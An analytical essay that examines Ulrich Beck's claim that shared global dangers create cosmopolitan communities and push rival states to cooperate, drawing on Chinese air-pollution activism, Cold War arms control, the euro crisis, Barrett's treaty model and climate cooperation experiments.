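In China, Tyfield studied networks for low-carbon innovation, which he and Blok regard as a crucial test case for Beck's idea of cosmopolitization. Officials and companies praised international collaboration as "win-win", but he found an intense state-led effort to catch up with foreign technology. Direct interview questions produced little, so the researchers organized workshops where Chinese and European participants could build enough trust to speak candidly. In a later note, *Realizing the Beckian vision*,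 Tyfield used China's low-carbon cities to question whether Beck's hope of good side effects from bad events was the best way to develop his programme.

### The air over Beijing

Air pollution in China is the most revealing case because ordinary citizens drove the response. In *Cosmopolitan Risk Community and China's Climate Governance*, Zhang (2015) starts the story in 2008, when American Olympic athletes arrived in Beijing wearing masks and many Chinese felt insulted. The US embassy then began publishing its own measurements of PM2.5, fine particles that penetrate deep into the lungs. The Chinese government complained that this was illegal and disrespected national sovereignty, but by then much of the public sided with the foreign critics. Environmental groups launched a campaign called "I Monitor the Air for My Country", in which volunteers measured the air with handheld devices, and the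 web portal Sina published their readings for a month. The campaign spread to Tianjin, Shanghai and other cities, and the authorities brought forward their plans for stricter pollution control.

Zhang calls the people involved an "imagined community of respiration", adapting Anderson's phrase. Chinese residents, foreigners living in China, the embassy and the government all had to breathe the same air. This case is closer to Beck's idea than the port cities are, because people who had taken offence at foreigners three years earlier now used the foreigners' data against their own officials.

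It is harder to find obligation across the border. One activist told Zhang that if the government banned citizens from monitoring, at least the Americans could go on publishing. But the State Department described the monitors as a service for American citizens in China, and the Chinese public benefited only incidentally. In March 2025 the department stopped publishing readings from its embassies around the world, citing its budget. By then, Beijing's residents could rely on official Chinese figures. The people who had taken on duties towards each other were mainly Chinese, and the campaign's slogan appealed to them as patriots.

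Zhang concludes that not every global risk turns into global solidarity. She sees a "blind spot" in Beck's theory because he assumes that people who share a risk will come to see themselves as connected, without explaining how. The activists she studied used patriotism or foreign contacts as the situation required and trusted neither unconditionally. Some critics of climate policy in China had good reason for this distrust. Chinese factories exported solar panels to Europe and the United States and left toxic waste in Chinese villages, while customers abroad got clean electricity without any obligation to the villagers.

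### Frequent travellers and cosmopolitan nations

If climate communities consist largely of officials, experts and activists with foreign contacts, they are open to an objection that the American sociologist Craig Calhoun raised against cosmopolitanism in general. In 2002 he called it the "class consciousness of frequent travelers". People with the right passports and credit cards, he argued, cross borders easily and mistake this privilege for moral openness. They see belonging to a nation or a local community as something to escape. Poorer people cannot take this view, because they rely on such communities for what little protection they have against world markets.

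Beck and Levy answer that the objection applies to cosmopolitanism as a chosen outlook, whereas cosmopolitization happens to people who never chose it. It includes migrant nannies and farmers hit by floods as much as businessmen in airport lounges. They also argue that people need not choose between the nation and the world. In what they call the "cosmopolitan nation", people remain attached to their country, but human rights, world markets, migration, global youth movements and the presence of several world religions change what it means to belong to it. A state's legitimacy then depends partly on how it treats non-citizens. On this view, national loyalty can lead to wider obligations, as it did for the Chinese volunteers who monitored the air for their country.

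Germany's response to the refugees of 2015 shows what such a nation might look like. About 890,000 asylum seekers arrived that year, and many Germans explained their welcome by pointing to their country's past, including the flight of millions of Germans in 1945. They justified a costly obligation to strangers in national terms. But the obligation came from memory and asylum law, and had little to do with any danger that Germans and Syrians shared. The welcoming national mood was also short-lived. In March 2016 the European Union agreed to pay Turkey to hold migrants back, and in 2017 a party that had campaigned against Merkel's asylum policy entered the federal parliament.

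The reply answers half of Calhoun's objection. Beck does not ask anyone to give up their country, and many of the people he describes are not part of a travelling elite. Calhoun's complaint still holds for the people who act on a shared danger, because Beck's own researchers found them mostly in narrow circles.

### Europe, empire and East Asia

Gurminder Bhambra, a British sociologist, objects to Beck's version of history, in which a first modern age of nation-states gives way to a second, cosmopolitan one. She argues that the leading European states of the first age were empires, which had bound distant people to Europe by conquest, slavery and forced trade long before anyone worried about the climate. Describing the presence of strangers as new ignores how they came to be connected to Europe, and so why they might have a claim. It treats a descendant of colonial subjects who moves to Britain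 or France as a newcomer to whom the hosts may be generous, although her family has been part of the same political history for centuries.

Beck accepted much of the broader charge of Eurocentrism. In Nagoya he admitted that in *Risk Society* he had generalized from his own society, and he quoted four biases that Calhoun had found in cosmopolitan theories. In Calhoun's view, these theories reflect the perspective of the rich, have Western roots, present cosmopolitanism as an escape from culture and exaggerate how evenly the world is connected. Beck replied that these biases were "exactly what cosmopolitan sociology has to overcome", and that Europeans could understand their own path to modernity only if they also looked at it from outside.

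The Korean sociologists Sang-Jin Han and Young-Hee Shim argued that the idea of a risk society suits East Asia even better than the West, but that it has to include the "deficiency risks" that rapid development also produced there, such as contaminated food and fraudulent construction. The Sampoong department store in Seoul, which collapsed in 1995 and killed 502 people after its owners had added an extra floor, could be added as an example. Beck welcomed this correction, but it weakens his case for a global community. Deficiency risks are mostly regional, and people who fear unsafe buildings more than melting ice sheets have a dispute with their own building inspectors and little in common with Europeans.

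The dialogue corrected Beck's view of Japan and South Korea, but both are rich countries, so it did little to address Calhoun's point about the perspective of the rich. It hardly addressed Bhambra's argument. The Nagoya lecture mentions colonies only in a quotation from Calhoun, and it still starts from an age of nation-states.

### Inequality, power and "cooperate or fail"

Luke Martell, another British sociologist, argued in 2009 that Beck had nothing new to say about global inequality and overlooked the power that goes with it. When some countries are far stronger than others, what looks like cultural mixing or a common defence of human rights may be the strong imposing their preferences. *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011) records similar worries among some of the scholars who met Beck in Munich in 2010. The historian Lawrence Culver noted that climate change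 threatens people so unequally that the Cold War fits Beck's theory better, since a nuclear exchange could have destroyed everyone. Bavaria, for example, was already planning for changes in Alpine snowmelt, with money that Bangladesh did not have. The literary scholar Cheryl Lousley was uneasy about the language of force, because she saw little room to contest the terms of a community that risk compels people to form.

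Critics who say that Beck ignored unequal exposure to danger are wrong about his later work. In 1986 he wrote that poverty is hierarchic and smog democratic, which suggests that everybody suffers alike, but he later insisted that catastrophic risk follows the poor. Dangerous industries move to places where people are too poor to refuse them, and disasters do the most damage where houses are weak and insurance is rare. This creates a difficulty for his theory of community, because Beck and Levy had based the community on people's fear for their own survival, and the more danger is concentrated among the poor, the less the rich need to fear it.

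In his 2006 lecture, Beck warned against "fake cosmopolitanism", in which a state uses the language of peace, human rights or global justice to extend its own dominance. His example was the Iraq war. Beck therefore saw the danger Martell describes, but his warning is hard to apply because he also expects genuine cooperation to serve national interests.

A treaty between Australia and Tuvalu shows how hard it can be to tell real cosmopolitanism from fake. Tuvalu is a Pacific state of about 11,000 people on low-lying atolls. Under the treaty, in force since 2024, up to 280 Tuvaluans a year may settle in Australia, and Australia promises help after natural disasters. In return, Tuvalu needs Australia's agreement before making security arrangements with other states, in practice mainly China. Few governments have accepted such a concrete duty towards people threatened by climate change, but Australia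 did so partly out of strategic interest. The answer depends on how much say Tuvalu had in the terms, and Beck gives no rule for judging that.

The geographer Heike Egner challenged Beck's slogan "cooperate or fail" by asking why anyone should expect people to understand a global danger in the same way. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Germany turned against nuclear power, while France, Sweden, the United States and even Japan reacted more moderately. If Western countries with similar values could not agree, she doubted that the rest of the world would, and she called the imperative "rather optimistic, if not naïve" and a Western, perhaps German, notion. Beck and Levy can reply that a risk community needs only shared exposure, and that its members may interpret the danger differently. Shared exposure is enough to start an argument across borders but not to create obligations, because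 people who disagree about whether reactors are a danger or a remedy will also disagree about what they owe their neighbours.

Egner also asked who decides what counts as failing. Beck's slogan implies that countries which refuse to cooperate will all fail together, but on climate change they would fail at different times and to different extents. When she wrote, governments had settled on a limit of two degrees of warming, and several low-lying island states were already protesting that they could not survive that much. A rich country with high ground can miss the target, spend more on dykes and reservoirs and carry on for decades, and its government may conclude that it can wait.

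## How shared danger is meant to make rival states cooperate

Beck wanted to explain cooperation without counting on goodwill, so a government that thinks it can wait behind higher dykes is his hardest case. His answer is that such a government misjudges its own interests. He never set the argument out in order, but his lectures contain four premises:

1. No state can cope alone with dangers that cross its borders.
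2. Once the public recognizes such a danger, enemies have to communicate about it.
3. A government that refuses to take part pays a political price.
4. States that bind themselves to one another win back power that each has lost on its own.

If all four are true, even selfish governments that dislike each other should end up cooperating.

### Talking to enemies and the price of refusing

If coping with a global danger means removing it, it is hard to dispute that no state can cope alone. No government can stop the sea from rising by cutting only its own emissions. But a state can also cope by adapting, as the Dutch have done for centuries, and a state that needs partners does not necessarily need its rivals. In the 2008 lecture, Beck says that every player in world politics depends on alliances. During the Cold War, however, states joined alliances because they feared the other alliance.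 A danger that no state can manage alone may only push states closer to their existing allies.

Beck's claim that danger makes enemies talk has better support. He describes a world in which nations, religions and businesses are all absorbed in their own concerns until a danger upsets their priorities and gives them a subject they cannot avoid. In a later version of the lecture, *Living in and coping with world risk society* (Beck, 2011), he calls risk a "compulsory medium of communication". India and Pakistan behave much as he would expect. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of where these are every January since 1992, even after they fought each other in 1999. Both countries have also kept enlarging their arsenals, which suggests that enemies may be able to keep talking while agreeing on very little.

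The penalties for refusing to cooperate are supposed to move states from talk to action. Beck says that public fear penalises those who resist, even when they are acting legally. Shell, for example, faced this pressure over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, although it had a British government licence. In *We Do Not Live in an Age of Cosmopolitanism* (2014), he adds that countries which try to isolate themselves meet moral condemnation from abroad.

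International condemnation can harm a state, as France found in 1995. President Jacques Chirac announced up to eight nuclear tests in French Polynesia, which no treaty forbade. Protesters rioted in Tahiti, shoppers from Australia to Scandinavia boycotted French wine, and several of France's European partners voted against it at the United Nations. France stopped after six tests. The backlash hurt Chirac, but he still carried out most of the programme, and he had promised from the start that France would sign a complete test ban afterwards. Defying foreigners can also win a government votes at home, in which case it loses nothing by refusing to cooperate.

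### Golden handcuffs and cosmopolitan realpolitik

The premise about winning back power is Beck's most original, and he applies it first to the economy. A company that can move its profits abroad can play governments off against one another, so each cuts its taxes and they all collect less. A government that insists on its independence keeps the right to set any rate but loses much of the revenue. If governments agree on a minimum rate, each gives up part of that right but can tax the company again. Beck calls a dense network of such commitments "golden handcuffs". In European Alternatives' 2010 interview *The necessity of a cosmopolitan outlook*, he describes the principle as "self-empowerment through self-deprivation of power" and argues that cooperation across borders makes national sovereignty possible, rather than the other way round.

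In 2021 more than 130 countries did roughly what Beck recommended when they agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinational companies. Four years later the United States persuaded the other members of the G7 to exempt American companies from the main rules. The agreement had given every government a reason to join, but the United States, which had the most large companies, needed the others least. Smaller states are tempted instead to free-ride on other states' restraint.

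Beck calls a foreign policy built on this principle cosmopolitan realpolitik. Realpolitik usually means pursuing the national interest through power and calculation, regardless of morality, and Beck keeps the interest and the calculation. In *Living in and Coping with World Risk Society*, a lecture he gave in Moscow, Beck (2012) explains that governments need not sacrifice their interests or share any ideals, but they have to recognize the legitimate interests of others and include them when they work out their own. After jointly limiting themselves several times, they acquire what he calls "reflexive national interests".

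Beck takes his model from Bernard Mandeville, whose *Fable of the Bees* (1714) argued that private vices could produce public benefits. But Mandeville thought this required a skilful politician, and no politician stands above the states. Beck partly concedes the point, saying that cosmopolitan realpolitik "by no means always works" and that its success depends on the norms and institutions within which governments decide. This makes the argument partly circular, because rivals need shared institutions before they can safely limit themselves, but must limit themselves to create those institutions.

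Beck calls a state that would pursue such a policy a cosmopolitan state. He expected nation-states to survive and did not mean a world government. In 2008 he contrasted the cosmopolitan state with the neo-liberal one, which makes alliances abroad for the benefit of capital. The cosmopolitan state would ally with other governments and with citizens' movements to regain control over markets and protect diversity. He also drew a parallel with the end of Europe's religious wars. People of different faiths could live in the same country once states stopped enforcing one faith, and in his view people of different nationalities could do the same if the state stopped identifying with one nation.

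The European Union came closest to what Beck had in mind. In Moscow, he complained that people could imagine it only as a superstate or as a club of sovereign states, and that both ideas assume that whatever Europe gains, its members lose. He thought the member countries were already too mixed for that to be true, and compared them to scrambled eggs, which can't be separated into yolk and white. Britain has since left, so separation is possible, but the years of negotiation over the Northern Irish border suggest that the comparison had some merit.

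Cooperation among such states would differ in kind from ordinary diplomacy. In *Kosmopolitanisme som forestillede globale risikofællesskaber*, the Danish version of an essay on global risk communities, Beck distinguishes simple from transformative cooperation. In simple cooperation, states work together without being changed by it. Transformative cooperation changes their innermost workings and makes national politics more cosmopolitan. Golden handcuffs seem to need the transformative kind, because a government that has only coordinated its policy with others can easily stop doing so.

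### The Cold War precedent

Beck's main historical precedent is the nuclear stalemate between the United States and the Soviet Union. He argues that once a war would have destroyed both sides, victory and defeat lost their meaning, and the enemies had to create institutions that let them live with the threat. This case fits his definitions far better than the Greek and Turkish earthquakes do, because people created the danger, and nuclear war never happened and so remained a risk in his sense.

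In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and for almost two weeks the two governments were probably closer to nuclear war than at any other time. They also struggled to communicate quickly. A long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach Washington, and the Soviet ambassador later recalled handing his telegrams to a messenger on a bicycle. Khrushchev finally announced the withdrawal of the missiles over Radio Moscow, partly to save time. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

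The following June the two governments agreed to set up the "hotline", a teleprinter link between them. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The hotline is the better evidence for Beck. People had proposed such a link since at least 1960, but neither government built one until the crisis changed their minds. The link dealt with the danger itself and had little use apart from preventing an accidental war. It provided only contact, though both sides had organized it in advance. Governments still turn to this kind of link first, as the United States did when it announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September 2026.

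The test ban was a binding commitment, and its causes are harder to separate. Washington and Moscow had been negotiating about testing since 1958. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test had dropped radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found strontium-90 from fallout in children's milk teeth. Parents and scientists in many countries demanded an end to testing. This helps Beck's case, because fallout, a side effect that crossed borders, had created an international public long before the Cuban crisis. But the two governments also wanted to make it harder for other countries, especially China, to acquire the bomb. They reached agreement largely by leaving out underground tests, whose inspection they had disputed, and both carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign and tested above ground until 1974 and 1980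 respectively.

Neither superpower ever came close to sharing authority over its weapons. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed an international body to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and no later crisis led the two states to revive it, although the danger had grown enormously.

Beck, in *How Climate Change Might Save the World*, contrasts a logic of war, in which states rearm, with a logic of risk, in which they cooperate across borders to avert a catastrophe. During the Cold War, states did both. After they had to back down over Cuba, the Soviet leaders resolved never to be so weak again and built missiles until they had caught up. By 1986 the two sides had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. The stalemate that Beck credits with producing cooperation depended on each side's ability to destroy the other, so rearmament was part of how that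 cooperation came about.

His argument is stronger for Ostpolitik, the West German policy of reconciliation with the communist East. Willy Brandt was mayor of West Berlin when East Germany built the Wall in 1961, and the Western powers let it stand because they did not want to risk a war. Brandt concluded that he could help the people behind the Wall only by negotiating with their government. At Christmas 1963 West Berliners made more than a million visits to relatives in the East, and as chancellor from 1969 Brandt signed treaties with Moscow, Warsaw and East Berlin. The nuclear threat had ruled out force, but earlier West German governments had faced the same threat and refused to recognize East Germany. The policy also depended on Brandt drawing a new conclusion and on the election that brought him to power.

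Ostpolitik helped prepare the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states accepted Europe's borders and promised to respect human rights. The Act was not legally binding, but citizens in Moscow and Prague formed groups to hold their governments to its human rights promises, and these groups became an important part of the opposition to communist rule. The binding nuclear treaties, by contrast, hardly changed how either superpower governed its people. Transformative cooperation may therefore begin with an agreement that is not legally binding.

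The Cold War's institutions also lasted only as long as states were willing to maintain them. By December 2014 the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *How the European Project Can be Saved* described the confrontation with nuclear-armed Russia as the defining issue in European politics. In February 2026 New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired without a replacement. Russia and the United States still had more than 10,000 warheads between them, so the danger that Beck thought had forced them to cooperate remained.

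### The crisis of 2008 and the euro

Beck gave his 2008 lecture during the financial crisis and thought he could see a cosmopolitan moment happening. He said the sudden urgency might lead governments to take binding decisions about money worldwide, even though each had a veto and their interests conflicted. But he admitted that so far they had rescued their banks separately.

The details support him. The crisis forced governments to communicate, but at first they mostly complained. On 30 September Ireland guaranteed the deposits and most of the debts of its main banks without consulting its neighbours. Savers began to move money out of British banks, the British government protested, and within a week Germany promised to protect its own savers. On 8 October Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the assets of an Icelandic bank.

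More cooperation followed than Beck could have known about when he spoke. On the same day that Britain froze the Icelandic assets, six central banks cut their interest rates together. The American central bank offered to lend dollars to 14 others but turned several more away. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, including China and Russia, agreed in London to triple the lending resources of the International Monetary Fund. In an article reprinted as *Ulrich Beck on the need for a united Europe*, Beck saw the seeds of a united global solution in such steps and urged Europe to build on them because "the more cosmopolitan our politics becomes, the more nationally successful it will be". As cosmopolitan realpolitik predicts, the leaders had good selfish reasons to agree, since each country's exporters depended on the others' recovery. But they did not create the international constitution Beck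 had called for. Most of the willingness to coordinate faded when the panic passed, and by 2010 governments were arguing about who should cut spending first.

The euro is a harder test, because European governments had bound themselves to a shared currency years before the danger arrived. In *Time to Get Angry, Europe*, Beck argues that the founders deliberately introduced a currency without a political union. They expected the resulting problems to force selfish governments to extend the union, on the principle "cooperate or bust". This is more or less what happened when several member states came close to bankruptcy after 2009. The euro countries set up a permanent rescue fund of 500 billion euros in 2012, and in 2014 the European Central Bank took over the supervision of their largest banks. Governments had refused for years to share this authority, but gave it up under the threat of collapse.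 No other case comes as close to showing that danger can produce the highest degree of cooperation.

But in Moscow Beck said that fear for the euro had turned "reciprocity into hegemony", because the countries that lent the money dictated terms to those that needed it. Even France had to follow Berlin's lead. Governments had also bypassed parliaments and the Union's own institutions. Danger had produced cooperation but not the recognition of others as equals, which is the point of the cosmopolitan ideal. The euro also gives little reason to expect rivals elsewhere to cooperate. Its members were allies with a common currency, a central bank and decades of shared law, and the United States and China share none of these.

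By this time Beck was describing two possible futures. In the first, named after the philosopher Hegel, people's selfish aims lead over the course of history to a reasonable result, so threatened governments cooperate. He named the second after Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi party and defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy. In that future, governments make the state of emergency normal, and the crisis becomes a struggle for power that encourages nationalism. In 2008 Beck had introduced Schmitt chiefly as a thinker who could not imagine an emergency that united friend and foe. In 2012 he admitted that little was known about how the two tendencies mix.

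### Strong and weak versions of the claim

Beck's claim about states has a strong version, in which danger produces cooperation, and a weak one, in which danger creates a chance of cooperation and changes what governments can justify. He moved between them, sometimes within a page. The strong version appears in his slogans, such as "either Kant or catastrophe! either cooperate or fail!" in 2011. The weak one appears in the 2007 text of his London lecture, where he follows the philosopher Hannah Arendt and says that the shock of danger opens the possibility of a new beginning, which people often fail to see or use. The 2008 lecture contains both. In it, Beck promises a community of fate but allows for a retreat into the nation, and he says that the world needs an international constitution and then adds, "Of course, this may not happen." In 2008 and 2012 his central sentence was that the expectation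 of disaster "produces a compulsion to act", but in the 2014 chapter it "might produce" one.

"Cooperate or fail" is closer to advice than to a prediction. It means that governments must cooperate to avoid failure, and a government may fully understand this and still not cooperate.

The strong version of the claim, that shared danger forces states to cooperate, is easy to refute, at least if one sets a deadline. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and for the next 13 years the two blocs lived with a shared danger that everyone recognized. On the weapons themselves they achieved little more than a voluntary pause in testing, which they abandoned in 1961. A defender could reply that they did cooperate in 1963. But if the claim allows any delay and counts even a teleprinter line between Washington and Moscow as cooperation, hardly any outcome could refute it.

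Nobody can refute the weak version, which says that danger opens a chance for cooperation, because a chance that nobody takes leaves no trace. Some of the later texts make the thesis even harder to test. According to *Facing the Crisis* (2011), the community of fate is inescapable in both the Hegelian and the Schmittian scenario, so countries belong to it whether they help or fight each other. *Re-imagining the nation-state*, on the COVID-19 pandemic, suggests that the turn to assistance and solidarity in some states' policies may bring new evidence for Beck's thesis. But governments can pay their own citizens' wages and close their borders in the same week, as many did in March 2020.

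The other half of the weak version can be tested, because people leave records of how they justify what they do. In March 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower said that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons against military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Thirty years later Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". By then an American president could hardly have repeated Eisenhower's remark. Governments that want to ignore a danger also often show that they need an excuse, by claiming to do their share or disputing the science instead of saying that they do not care. The weak version would be wrong if governments could ignore a danger that most people recognized without offering excuses and without anyone at home or abroad demanding them.

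The nuclear case passes this test, but a change in what governments can justify may have little effect on what they do. In January 2022 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated the sentence from 1985. Seven weeks later Russia, one of the five, invaded Ukraine and made veiled nuclear threats to keep the others out. Governments can also use danger to justify things other than cooperation. Beck wrote that the community of fate might arise "beyond democracy". In the euro rescues, for example, ministers cited the emergency to rush decisions past their parliaments.

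### Metamorphosis and emancipatory catastrophism

In his last years Beck settled on the weak version and extended it. He argued that climate change had already changed how people see the world and what they think is right, whatever diplomats achieved, and he no longer looked for the effects of danger mainly in agreements between governments. He called this change metamorphosis to distinguish it from reform and revolution, which people intend. It happens as a side effect of ordinary life and changes the frame of reference people use to judge everything else, including the past. For example, a power station that once meant progress comes to look like a harm to people not yet born.

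In *Emancipatory catastrophism*, Beck (2015) describes this process in three parts. The expectation of a global catastrophe violates unwritten norms that people hold sacred. This causes an "anthropological shock", which marks people's memory and changes how they expect to live. A social catharsis follows, in which they connect things they had kept apart and begin to see new duties. Beck stresses that the process is not automatic and depends on groups of activists, scholars and artists who explain what the threat is, who the victims are and who bears responsibility. This is an important correction to the earlier lectures, in which the danger itself seemed to force cooperation.

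Beck's main example is again Hurricane Katrina, but now he looks at scholars instead of television viewers. Before the storm, he says, American campaigners for environmental justice had paid little attention to floods, although researchers had long known that floods hit some groups harder than others. Afterwards the campaigners linked flooding to the history of racism, and the idea of environmental justice spread to other countries. As evidence of this spread, Beck cites a survey of studies from South Africa, Taiwan, Sweden and elsewhere. But several of these studies appeared between 2000 and 2004, before the storm in August 2005, so Katrina cannot have prompted them. At most it strengthened an idea that was already spreading. Articles in academic journals are also weak evidence that the moral outlook of whole populations has changed.

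Beck's larger examples are Hiroshima and the Holocaust. He argues that some norms emerge only when someone violates them. The murder of the Jews broke no law of the Nazi state, yet after 1945 the Allies prosecuted its organizers for crimes against humanity. He thinks "Never again Hiroshima!" arose in the same way. These powerful cases fit awkwardly with his insistence that the expectation of catastrophe, rather than catastrophe itself, opens the cosmopolitan moment, because Hiroshima, the Holocaust and Katrina were all actual catastrophes. If new norms need actual victims to shock people, the expectation of a much warmer climate may be too weak to create them in time.

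Beck knew that his theory was compatible with repeated diplomatic failure. He wrote that climate change gives people the expectation that reform is urgent and possible "even if it fails at conferences and in politics". In *How Climate Change Might Save the World* he describes states that return to a national focus and paralyse cooperation, while change continues less visibly despite one disappointing climate conference after another. He expected more from large cities than from the United Nations. He also relied on economic self-interest, and in 2015 he cited China's boom in renewable energy to argue that Western climate sceptics were harming their own economies. That may well be right, but a government that builds solar factories to outsell its rivals is competing with them, and a shared danger need not have changed how it sees them.

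He also warned that metamorphosis might lead to "climate colonialism", and that a global catastrophe would be "the worst mode" of metamorphosis. This is honest, but if both a green world order and starvation count as metamorphosis, knowing that a metamorphosis is under way doesn't help us predict whether states will cooperate.

Marc Hudson, a British writer on climate politics, reviewed the article on emancipatory catastrophism a few months after Beck's death. In *Emancipating who from what*, Hudson (2015) argued that the article glossed over the ugly facts of climate change with wishful thinking. Daniel Levy, who had worked with Beck for years, is gentler. In *Cosmopolitanizing Catastrophism*, Levy (2016) keeps the idea that perceptions of catastrophe can reshape societies but proposes calling this catastrophism "cosmopolitan" instead of "emancipatory". The change is sensible, because a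 disaster can make people feel connected without making them freer.

Norms can matter even without treaties, though they may take a long time to have an effect. The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, but the United States did not ratify it until 1988. For decades, survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki told their stories in schools and at the United Nations, the kind of work that Beck assigns to activists. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether, and it came into force in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

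## Why states facing the same danger may still not cooperate

Beck thought that a government misjudges its own interests when it refuses to join others against a global danger. Many economists think it may be judging them correctly. If enough other countries cut their emissions, a country that does nothing gets a safer climate without paying for it. A government can free-ride in this way even if it understands the danger and wishes other countries well, so better science or more goodwill would not necessarily stop it.

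### A treaty among a hundred countries

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would join a voluntary treaty. Suppose N identical countries each choose whether to cut emissions. Each cut costs the country making it an amount c and gives every country, including that one, a benefit b, because they all share one atmosphere. No country gains by cutting alone if b is smaller than c, but every country gains when all of them cut if b times N is larger than c.

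The signatories jointly choose whatever is best for their group. If k countries sign and cut, each gains k times b and loses c, so cutting is worthwhile for them once k is at least c/b. Barrett shows that membership settles at the smallest whole number that meets this condition.

In an example with 100 countries, each country that cuts emissions bears a cost of 4.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If five countries sign a treaty to cut, each member gains 5 at a cost of 4.5, for a net gain of 0.5. No member leaves, because the remaining four would then gain only 4 each, less than their cost, and would stop cutting, so the country that left would gain nothing. No outsider joins, because each already gains 5 for free and would net only 1.5 as a sixth member. If all 100 countries cut, each would net 95.5.

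A greater danger means that each cut prevents more harm, so b rises. The table keeps the cost at 4.5.

| Benefit of one cut to every country (b) | Countries that cut | Gain of each country that cuts | Gain of each outsider | Gain of each country if all 100 cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 95.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 195.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 8 | 395.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 495.5 | (no outsiders) | 495.5 |

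When the danger doubles, the treaty shrinks from five members to three. Three countries now gain enough from one another's cuts to make them worthwhile, so the others can leave the cutting to them. All 100 countries cut only when b, a country's own benefit from its cut, exceeds c, the cost of making it, and then each would cut without a treaty.

In the model, therefore, a greater danger narrows cooperation over most of the range rather than widening it. At the top of the range, countries no longer need to cooperate, because each cuts out of self-interest. Their simultaneous cuts may look as though fear has united them. Large treaties are possible, but only where they achieve little. If b is 1 and c is 149, a treaty can hold 150 countries together, but each gains only 1.

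Barrett assumes that governments always keep their word and still finds that few states join the treaty, because a sovereign state can refuse to sign.

The model is deliberately simple. It treats countries as identical, but China and the United States together emit about two fifths of the world's carbon dioxide, so each gets a noticeable share of the benefit from its own cuts, while Chad gets almost none from its own. Countries in the model cannot pay one another, restrict one another's trade or persuade one another. Their costs also never change, although the price of solar power has fallen by about 90 percent since 2010, partly because a few governments subsidised it early. Karp and Simon find that the three-member result fails under some other assumptions about costs, and they calculate how far costs would have to fall to support a treaty of any given size. So nobody should expect a real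 climate treaty to have exactly three members. The model's explanation of why countries stay out is harder to dismiss, because it needs only the assumption that other countries will act anyway.

### Laboratory games about collective danger

Cuts in this model make the world safer gradually, whereas Beck wrote about catastrophes. If disaster strikes only when total effort falls below some threshold, one country's share may decide the outcome, so even a selfish country has a reason to contribute. Experimenters have tested this with students and real money.

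Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave each player in groups of six €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put nothing, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held €120 at the end, everyone kept the rest of their money. Otherwise, they all risked losing it, with a probability of 90 percent for ten of the groups, 50 percent for another ten and 10 percent for the last ten. Five groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one when it was 50 percent and none when it was 10 percent.

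A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. Contributing therefore made good sense only at the highest risk. This partly supports Beck, since groups cooperated more when disaster was more probable. But half of the groups failed even when failure would almost certainly cost players their remaining money, though Milinski and colleagues report that these groups came close.

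Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied whether players knew exactly how much their group had to contribute to avoid a shared loss. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each, and every chip bought paid five cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost a large sum. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. Where the number of chips needed or the size of the loss was uncertain, a spinning wheel on a computer screen determined it at the end.

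| What the players knew | Groups (out of 10) that avoided the loss | Average number of chips per group |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 150 chips, loss of €15 | 8 | 150.9 |
| Limit of 150 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 | 155.5 |
| Limit between 100 and 200 chips, loss of €15 | 0 | 77.2 |
| Limit between 100 and 200 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 | 79.9 |

When only the limit was uncertain, players proposed a target of 166 chips and pledged 158 on average, more than the groups who knew that they needed 150. But they contributed about half of what they had pledged. When the limit was certain, 98 percent of players contributed at least as much as they had promised, and a single defector caused each of the two failures.

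The prices explain the difference. If the limit is exactly 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips, a player can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. If the limit may lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional €1 chip in that range lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets the usual five cents. The chip is worth €2 to all ten players together, but the buyer gets only 20 cents for €1, so selfish players stop buying.

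This is a serious problem for Beck because he made incalculability a mark of global risk. The experiment separates two kinds of uncertainty that he treated as one. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster will be does no harm to cooperation, but uncertainty about where the limit lies does great harm. Climate scientists face the second kind when they try to estimate how much warming an ice sheet can withstand. An incalculable limit gave each player a reason to think that the group had already done enough, or that it could never do enough. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012), a theoretical paper, adds that it matters little how much probability one gives to the extreme cases.

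The players at least knew the odds, but nobody can state the odds of some of Beck's dangers. Perhaps unknown odds frighten people into more caution, but they also give a reluctant government more room to argue.

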